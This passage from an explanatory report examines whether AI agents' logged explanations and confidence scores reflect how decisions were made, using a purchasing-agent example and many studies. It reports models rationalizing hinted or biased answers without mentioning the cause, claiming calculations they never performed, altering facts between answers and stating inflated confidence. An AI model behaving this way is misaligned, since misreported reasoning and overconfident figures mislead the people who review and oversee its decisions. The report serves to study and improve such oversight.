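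The purchasing agent wrote its log entry after placing the order. If "1,240 orders" first appeared in that entry, it cannot have influenced the purchase. An explanation written afterwards can still be faithful if it accurately describes what led to the decision.

### What the test misses

Changing one number at a time can make an important reason seem irrelevant. Suppose the agent accepts supplier B if it has either a low price or a good delivery record. Changing only the price then has little effect, because the delivery record is enough. The company would have to change both to discover that the price matters. The hypothetical counts below are out of 100 runs each.

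| Supplier B's delivery record | B chosen at a quote of 88 | B chosen at a quote of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 of 40 on time | 88 | 85 |
| 12 of 40 on time | 80 | 15 |

At the higher price, the agent chooses supplier B in 3 fewer runs with the real delivery record and in 65 fewer with the poor one. The price did not decide this order, but the agent does take prices into account.

Researchers can vary all the attributes at random and estimate the average effect of each one, as *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) does for a model that scores job candidates. In the supplier table, the average effect of price is 34 points, which describes neither row well. If the agent treated a low price as an advantage for a punctual supplier and as a warning sign for an unreliable one, the two effects could cancel out, and the average would show no effect of price.

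Edited inputs can also look unnatural. If the quote rises to 112 but an email in the agent's files still calls supplier B the cheapest option, the agent may react to the contradiction rather than the price. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied the editing method from *Walk the Talk?* to breast cancer records, and the edited records were medically inconsistent. For their own test, they compared real records that differed in at most two features. Karvonen and colleagues used model judges to discard edits that changed several things at once.

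The test also covers only the changes a tester thinks of making. A price that has no effect at 12% above supplier A's might have a large effect at 50% above. The deciding factor might also be something nobody edited, such as the order of the suppliers. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for such factors in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The search reports a factor only if changing it significantly alters the decisions and the model's reasoning does not mention it.

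Asking an agent what would have changed its decision is a poor substitute for testing it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, based on age and education. They then asked each model for the smallest change that would reverse its prediction. On average, only 36% of the proposed changes reversed it.

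When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, 97% of the suggested changes worked, but most were much larger than necessary. In a similar task on house prices, o3 often had to change a house's details so that its own predicted price would be above $1.5 million. In 46% of those cases, it answered with the largest house the data allowed. If a manager asks the purchasing agent at what price it would have chosen supplier A, the answer may be just as unreliable.

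### Reasons that models leave out

Turpin and colleagues drew attention to unfaithful explanations in 2023. In one of their tasks, as Matton and colleagues describe it, a model had to choose between two people in an ambiguous situation. The question included weak evidence that could justify either choice, and models used that evidence to rationalize choices that reflected social bias.

Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. The explanations often cited age but never gender. One explanation for the second version presented being 54 as an advantage, although the model had mostly rejected the 54-year-old in the first.

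Another common experiment adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model's answer changes when researchers remove the hint, the hint influenced it, and they can check whether the explanation mentioned the hint. Chen and colleagues used this design on reasoning models in 2025. According to the summary in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), the models' explanations seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

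Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) also found models that adopted a hinted answer and then justified it without mentioning the hint. They could predict this from the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) concludes that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer before they write out any reasoning.

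Hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looks for the problem in ordinary questions. It uses 4,834 pairs of questions that ask for the same comparison in opposite directions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. The correct answer is "yes" for exactly one question in each pair.

Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that a river in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, because the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. In the example the paper prints, its explanation was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

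Some models changed numbers to suit their answers. For instance, a model would give the same film different release dates in its explanations for the two questions, so that it could answer both the same way. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, and a reviewer with only one log entry would have nothing to compare it with.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, in a direction that matched the model's general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

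The low rates for stronger models are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of inconsistency on simple factual questions. The cause of the inconsistency is also uncertain. Different wording may lead a model to recall different facts, which may then determine its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalization is more likely, partly because they detected some of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

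Tapwal and colleagues tested models that judge other models' work. Five small open-weight models compared pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases of each other. The researchers changed only the labels, which attributed each summary to a language model or to older software. After seeing false labels and then the true ones, the judges changed their verdict in 75% to 85% of cases.

The paper also claims that when a label left the verdict unchanged, judges still largely rewrote their explanations, with an average change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These values are hard to believe because, by the paper's own formula, anything above 0.5 means that the numerical representations of the two texts point in broadly opposite directions, which would be strange for two explanations of the same verdict.

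The results on verdicts are also mixed. When judges gave a direct verdict, false labels alone hardly moved them towards the summary those labels favoured, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. A change in procedure helped, which is the most useful finding for log design. When judges had to write notes with quotations, lock them, and score the summaries only from those notes, they changed their verdict in just 5% to 22% of cases after seeing the true labels.

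### Two cases from inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal computation directly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes doing this with Claude 3.5 Haiku on short problems.

One problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model could not easily calculate. It sometimes claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the user suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it to find intermediate values. For example, if the last step is to multiply the cosine by 5 and the suggested answer is 4, the model can write 0.8 for the cosine without calculating the cosine. A reviewer who checks the multiplication will find it correct.

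In the other case, the model gave the right number but wrongly explained how it got it. It added 36 and 59 using two methods at once. One estimated the size of the sum, the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people but had to develop its own way of adding. An agent that reports weighting price at 40% and delivery at 60% in a business decision may likewise be repeating how people describe such choices, although this experiment tested only arithmetic.

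These methods cannot yet check an agent's log. They capture only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needs several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. Faster tools exist, but Karvonen and colleagues found that three of them did not help another model predict which prompt edits would change a model's behaviour. The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. For now, rerunning the agent with a changed input is more practical.

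### Evidence that explanations are informative

Explanations can omit important influences and still be useful. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* argues that written reasoning can help with safety analysis without describing every step, because models also use it as a scratchpad for difficult tasks.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests usefulness directly. A model makes a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

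$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it scores 30%, because it gains 9 of the 30 percentage points available. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. The figure was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

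In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

Self-explanations also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, which could mean that a model has some access to its own decision process. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such access when they trained two small models to predict how prompt edits would change behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The tasks and models differ, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

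*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), which is closer to the purchasing agent's task, compares the reasons models gave for choosing hotels with the attributes that affected their choices. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across models. But models rarely mentioned the number of reviews, which accounted for 9.4% of the measured influence. A hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. Brand accounted for 2.0%, yet one model cited it in up to 55% of its reasons.

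*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar partial match between the attribute that models named as decisive and the one that drove their choices.

### Can models report their own decision weights?

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models can accurately report numbers about their own decisions. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences and asked them to describe those preferences.

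They first invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as between flats or between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and each character gave each attribute a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher total

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character but never showed them the weights. They then had each model make 5,000 new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights it was actually using. Finally, in separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute.

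The reported weights correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The actual weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense. The original models, without the new preferences, had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on examples of correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a sceptical review, calls this work the most carefully controlled positive result in its field.

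A correlation of 0.54 still leaves many individual reports wrong. If the actual and reported weights followed a joint normal distribution centred on zero, the model would get the sign wrong for about a third of the attributes, for instance by reporting a preference for high ceilings when it prefers low ones. With a correlation of 0.75, it would get the sign wrong for nearly a quarter. The real weights were not normally distributed, so these shares are only a rough guide.

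The experiment also does not show that the models examined their own processing, because training on the choices may have taught them to describe the preferences as a side effect. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar design and also measures faithfulness as the correlation between the weights a model uses and the weights it reports.

Plunkett and colleagues studied models under very different conditions from those that produce an ordinary log entry. They knew which five attributes mattered and asked about every one, whereas a purchasing agent chooses which reasons to mention and can leave out the preferred-vendor rule. The researchers also averaged ten answers for each set of weights, while a log usually holds one explanation of one decision. They asked the model only for weights, so it had no purchase to justify to a manager.

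The correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 are probably the most relevant to an ordinary agent, since they were measured on preferences that nobody had instilled, in models not yet trained to report them. Even these may overstate the models' ability to introspect, because a model can guess some ordinary preferences from what most people like.

A reviewer usually wants to know whether supplier B was really 12% cheaper and whether price decided this order. An accurate weight could show only that the agent generally gives price more weight than punctuality. A company could still use the method on its own agent by asking for the weights many times and comparing the answers with weights estimated from reruns with randomly varied quotes and delivery records. If price has the largest stated weight but changing the quoted price in the reruns has almost no effect on the agent's choices, managers should stop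 treating price as the explanation for its purchases.

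## Confidence percentages and risk scores that models assign themselves

The purchasing agent's log entry ends with "confidence 94%". Such a figure usually appears in a log because a prompt or log template calls for one, and the model writes the number the same way it writes the rest of the sentence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) told an agent to write its next action on one line and, on the next, its confidence that it would complete the task, as a whole number from 0 to 100.

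Sometimes the software running an agent supplies the confidence number. Hathidara's program recorded 50% whenever the agent omitted its confidence or formatted it wrongly. On a simulated shopping site, the untrained agent got the format right in only 8% of samples, so most of its recorded confidence values were this default. A company log that used the same rule would contain many 50% entries that the model didn't write.

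A company can also obtain a confidence figure without asking the model for one. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

| Method | Supplier example | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The model writes "94%" | The number the model produces when asked |
| Token probabilities | The model gives "B" a probability of 0.72 as its next word and "A" 0.08, so B has 90% of the total for the two | How strongly the model favours B at the moment it answers |
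| Repeated samples | The agent chooses supplier B in 88 of 100 runs | How consistently the agent makes this choice |
| Fitted model | A regression on past orders gives a 78% chance of on-time delivery | How often similar orders arrived on time |

Only the fitted model uses past outcomes. If the agent misread the delivery record in the same way every time, it could choose supplier B in all 100 runs and still be wrong. The four figures also mean different things, so if a log labels a number only "confidence", the reviewer has to guess which of the four it is.

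### Scoring confidence against outcomes

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Prediction markets and forecasting websites are well calibrated. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions from four platforms, in which events forecast at p% happened about p% of the time.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being very useful. If an agent logs 70% confidence for each of ten decisions and seven turn out well, it is perfectly calibrated, but a manager can't tell which three to check. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to the decisions that succeed. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and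 1 is perfect.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose the purchasing agent logged ten decisions at 94% and seven were right. Its confidence was 24 percentage points too high, and its Brier score is

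$$\frac{7 \times 0.06^2 + 3 \times 0.94^2}{10} \approx 0.268$$

An agent that always logged 50% would have scored 0.25. The three confident errors account for about 99% of the total, since each adds 0.88 and each correct decision adds only 0.004. The next table compares other ways the agent could have logged the same ten decisions.

| Logged confidence | Average minus success rate | Brier score | Discrimination |
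|---|---|---|---|
| 94% for all ten | +24 points | 0.268 | 0.5 |
| 50% for all ten | −20 points | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| 99% for the seven right, 95% for the three wrong | +28 points | 0.271 | 1 |
| 90% for the seven right, 30% for the three wrong | +2 points | 0.034 | 1 |

The fourth row has the worst Brier score, but its numbers are more useful than those in the first three. A company that noticed the pattern could treat 95% as a warning and convert the agent's figures into realistic probabilities. Where the agent gave all ten decisions 94%, no conversion can separate the good decisions from the bad.

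An agent that is right 94% of the time would get three or more out of ten decisions wrong only about 2% of the time, so three errors in ten cast doubt on the 94% figure. Ten decisions are still too few to estimate the agent's success rate precisely, since the exact 95% binomial interval runs from about 35% to 93%.

### How overconfident agents are

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 difficult programming tasks. After one agent wrote a solution, a second agent running on the same model inspected it and estimated the probability that it was correct.

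| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and their estimates barely separated good solutions from bad ones. Seeing a plausible solution may have made this worse. In one case where the code failed, an agent that had only read the task gave a 45% chance of success and named a technical detail that would be hard to get right, while an agent that saw the finished code gave 82%. For all three models, estimates made before the work started were also slightly better at predicting which solutions would succeed, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

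Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. On a task for a library website, the standard reviewer gave a reasonable-looking one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct, but the fix failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, because it traced the new field and found that another function would drop it. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for correct and incorrect solutions, so the model got no better at spotting failures.

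Kaddour and colleagues improved that model's calibration by adjusting its original estimates to match the results. This is a modest achievement, because with a discrimination score of 0.58, the adjusted estimates must stay fairly close to 35% for most solutions. A manager could have worked out that figure from the success rate alone.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate under all three prompting methods it compares. It attributes this to agents justifying actions they have already committed to. Its assessment of how well the scores distinguish successes from failures is more favorable, and it concludes that the scores are useful for ranking decisions but not as probabilities unless someone recalibrates them.

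*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools that return noisy information, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. A purchasing agent that retrieves many pages about a supplier might therefore log a higher confidence score without making a better choice.

### Confidence as commitment

Stated confidence may indicate how committed a model is to its answer, even if it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to send it to a fictitious user or to reply "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they rated their confidence.

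Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 on the discrimination scale across all models, tests and prompts.

This difference could also arise if a model sent every answer whose confidence exceeded some cut-off. Confidence would then predict the choice very well, even if it reflected only the evidence for the answer. To test this, Kumaran took the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, with a median score of 0.64, but its median score for predicting correctness was 0.49, about chance. Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of evidence, so the test isn't conclusive, but the result is hard to explain if stated confidence is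 just a noisy estimate of being right.

In the same four models, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with scores of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. In an extreme case, Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence at 100 for more than 98% of its answers to a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, although none of the four models got half of those questions right.

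Token probabilities lose this advantage in models that reason at length before answering, probably because the uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make. Many commercial models also don't give users access to token probabilities, so a company may have only the stated confidence.

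The purchasing agent logged the 94% after it had placed the order. If the number mainly reflects the agent's commitment to its choice, it adds little information beyond the choice itself.

### Scores that no outcome can test

Language models that review scientific papers also express high confidence. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,000 reviews by five models with human reviews of the same 1,000 papers. The models were overconfident, and their ratings were more positive and varied less than the human ones. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers and found that most stated a confidence 0.3 to 0.8 points above the human average. Some models that gave lower ratings than human reviewers still expressed more confidence.

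These comparisons show that the models are more confident than people, but not how confident the models should be. No later event establishes whether a paper deserved a 6 or an 8, so nobody can compute a Brier score for a reviewer's confidence.

The purchasing agent's "risk score 0.18" has the same problem. Suppose the parts arrive three days late. If the score was the probability of any delay, its squared error is (1 − 0.18)², or about 0.67. If it was the probability of a delay of more than a week, the error is 0.18², or about 0.03. The score could also be the expected loss as a share of the order's value, which isn't a probability. Without a defined outcome, the reviewer can make the score look good or bad by choosing a definition after the delivery.

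"Confidence 94%" is only slightly better defined. It could refer to on-time delivery, which the company can observe later. It could also refer to whether supplier B was the better choice, which the company will never learn directly because it won't order the same batch from supplier A. A similar difficulty arises with the individual steps of a task. Several actions may be reasonable at any one step, so there is often no fact about whether a single step was correct. Hathidara avoids this by asking agents for the probability that the whole task will succeed.

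### What users infer from an answer

People estimate how reliable an answer is even when the model gives no number. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which the participants could not see. The main experiments had 301 participants.

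Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. They also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than was possible using the models' token probabilities. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Participants overestimated accuracy less and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when the wording of the explanation matched the model's token probability, for instance by opening with an expression of doubt when the probability was low.

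The models are old, and Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the size of the overestimate may not carry over to everyday use. The effect of length is still a concern for audit logs, because an agent can easily write a long rationale for a poor decision.

A confidence percentage is not enough if readers disagree about what it means. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports eight interviews in which some people took a chatbot's confidence to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

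Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, usually with an indicator of confidence or sources. Those who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence one. Among the indicators, trust was lowest for percentages (85% or 30%), although most interviewees had said they preferred them. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

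The small effect is reasonable in one respect, because each participant saw only one answer and couldn't learn whether the chatbot's 85% was reliable. A reviewer who reads "confidence 94%" in a single log entry can't tell whether that figure is reliable either.

### Forecasts with a scoreboard

Language models can produce good probabilities when someone defines the question and scores the answers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments between AI bots and professional human forecasters, with written criteria for deciding the outcome of each question. A typical question was whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a stock market listing before March 15, 2026.

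Metaculus has published the prompt that its own bots use for yes-or-no questions. The prompt gives the model the criteria for resolving the question and a summary of recent news. The model has to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each outcome, then end its answer with "Probability:" and a percentage. That percentage is text from a language model, like the purchasing agent's 94%, but Metaculus scores it once the outcome is known.

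*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

A team of all 274 bots did much worse, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points. Every bot submitted probabilities in the same format, so a reader could not have identified the good forecasters from a single number. In the spring tournament, Metaculus chose the ten-bot team based on the bots' results on questions that the professionals did not answer. The winning bot that season ran several research processes in parallel and combined the forecasts from multiple runs.

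The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, which makes the result less certain.

It is unclear how far this success extends to business decisions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, which predict an outcome if another event were to occur, as an open problem. A company choosing between suppliers A and B needs a conditional forecast for each, but it observes the result only for the supplier it orders from.

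Training against outcomes can also make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. Hathidara rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating probabilities that matched whether it completed simulated household tasks. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12, and the model did not become worse at the tasks. Most of the gain came from recognizing which tasks it would fail. The model was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, though someone reviewing a particular decision would want to know whether that attempt was good.

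### Making a logged probability informative

The purchasing agent's entry could instead read "78% that supplier B delivers the whole order by 12 March". The company can score this forecast after that date, and two reviewers would agree on the result.

The log also needs to record the model version, the prompt, and whether the 78% is a single answer, a combination of several runs or the output of a fitted model. If the company changes the model or the prompt, earlier results may no longer apply. The software should mark a missing value as missing rather than insert 50%.

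Finally, the reviewer needs to know how earlier forecasts turned out. To check a success rate of around 78% to within 5 points, the company would need about 260 completed orders with similar forecasts, assuming the orders are independent. A smaller record can still reveal severe overconfidence, as the ten decisions at 94% did.

The company should compare the agent's Brier score with that of a simple alternative, such as assigning every order supplier B's existing on-time rate of 77.5% (31 out of 40). If that rate holds, the alternative would score about 0.174. Unless the agent scores lower, its percentages add nothing to the delivery record.

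## How numbers and explanations affect human reviewers

Suppose a manager reads "93.4% on-time delivery across 1,240 orders" in the purchasing agent's log. The sentence may make her trust the agent more, believe that supplier B is punctual, or approve the order. Each effect can occur without the others. For example, she might doubt the figure but approve the order anyway because it costs little. Most experiments in this field measure only one or two of these effects, and most use chatbots' answers, not agents' logs.

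### Whether numbers persuade by themselves

*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots. Each robot crossed a field of rolling boulders and flowing lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. Two used ordinary sentences, one with reasons and one without. The third displayed only its Q-values, which are a program's estimates of how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. The researchers did not label these numbers or tell participants what each one meant or which action it belonged to.

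Participants took the numbers as a sign of intelligence. People with a background in AI found the robot that displayed numbers the hardest to understand but also considered it more intelligent. Many of them expected to be able to act on the numbers later, although a Q-value does not show why one action is better than another. People without that background could not follow the numbers and concluded from this that the robot must be intelligent. The manager reading the supplier entry likewise has no definition of its "risk score 0.18". However, the experiment measured only impressions. Participants did not have to approve anything the robot did, and no robot displayed false numbers.

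Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, found a similar response among 200 people with postgraduate degrees. He asked them to rate the quality of research from the abstracts of two published papers. He added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The equation made no sense there, but readers on average rated the research higher with it. Readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not show the effect. Technical training helped less in the robot experiment, perhaps because the Q-values were real output that an expert could hope to decode.

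An exact figure can also make its author seem more certain. *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people judged someone who gave a precise estimate to be more confident than someone who gave a round one. This inference is often sensible for people, since someone who has measured a table is more likely to give its length to the millimetre. It is unreliable for a language model, which can write "93.4%" as easily as "about 90%" whether or not it has any data.

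Scientific-looking details do not always make a claim more convincing. Tal and Wansink (2016) reported in *Blinded with Science* that people were more likely to believe a drug worked if its description included a simple graph that added no information. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) repeated the experiment four times, with 623 people in total, and found that text with a graph was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The findings on robots, equations and precise estimates may be more reliable, but each comes from a single paper with its own materials, so the size of any effect in an audit log is unknown.

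In the largest relevant experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models. The models changed people's opinions more when they included more factual claims in the conversation. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The experiment measured beliefs, but it did not isolate the effect of numbers, because many factual claims contain no figure. The models' task was also to persuade, whereas a company wants its purchasing agent to report.

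In an experiment with 205 participants, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that explanations with citations or statistics kept trust high even when the answer was wrong.

### Whether explanations help people spot errors

A longer explanation gives a reviewer more to check, so it could expose mistakes, but it could also just make the answer sound better. To distinguish these effects, researchers need to test explanations of both right and wrong answers. An informative explanation leads people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, while a merely persuasive one leads them to accept more of both.

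*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) ran this test with difficult science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The researchers recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves, and assigned 25 of them to each type of explanation. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

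| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People accepted the most wrong answers when they saw only an argument in favour, and the fewest when they saw arguments on both sides. People who saw the full reasoning made as many correct judgments as those who saw both sides, but only because they accepted more of the right answers. They caught errors at almost the same rate as people who saw no explanation, with a difference of less than a point.

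The study is too small to establish that arguments on both sides reduce errors. The rates of 46.9% and 54.2% match 45 and 52 wrong answers out of 96. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 21 percentage points fewer accepted errors to 7 points more. The paper's main text includes no significance tests.

The introduction also overstates the harm that explanations did. Palod and colleagues claim that written reasoning and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, compared with no explanation. In their results, false trust was lower with every type of explanation (40.9% to 43.9%) than without one (47.3%). The data better support the weaker criticism that one-sided explanations helped people recognize right answers but did not help them reject wrong ones.

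Participants were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. A different model had written the one-sided arguments after the AI answered, but participants said that 83% of them helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said the same of only 56.5% of the AI's own written reasoning. A manager who finds the purchasing agent's rationale clear has therefore learned little about whether it is faithful.

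Explanations helped most when people could not check the answer themselves. Participants who said they could not solve a problem judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation and between 51% and 59% with one. Those who said they already knew the solution did best without an explanation, judging 80% correctly, although these groups were small. A reviewer who can open the order database is more like the participants who knew the solution.

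### Sources, contradictions and citations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the person ended up agreeing with it.

The main experiment had 308 participants, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time, but participants did not know this. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table gives the share of questions that participants answered correctly.

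| Shown with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, though they still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. When Theta gave both an explanation and sources, people caught hardly any more errors than when it gave neither. They were also more confident in their own answers on the questions Theta got wrong, averaging 5.61 out of 7 with both and 4.92 with neither.

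The averages in the table depend on how often Theta is right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, explanations would produce more correct answers than sources once the model was right more than about 75% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would score about 75% with explanations and 71% with sources, even though explanations would lead them to catch far fewer of its errors. The share of errors caught is a more useful measure for an audit, because a company that compares log formats by overall accuracy could choose the one with which reviewers miss the most mistakes.

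Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. On questions that Theta got wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Those who opened a source also took about twice as long per question. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may come from more careful people clicking more. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which an agent's citations may not be.

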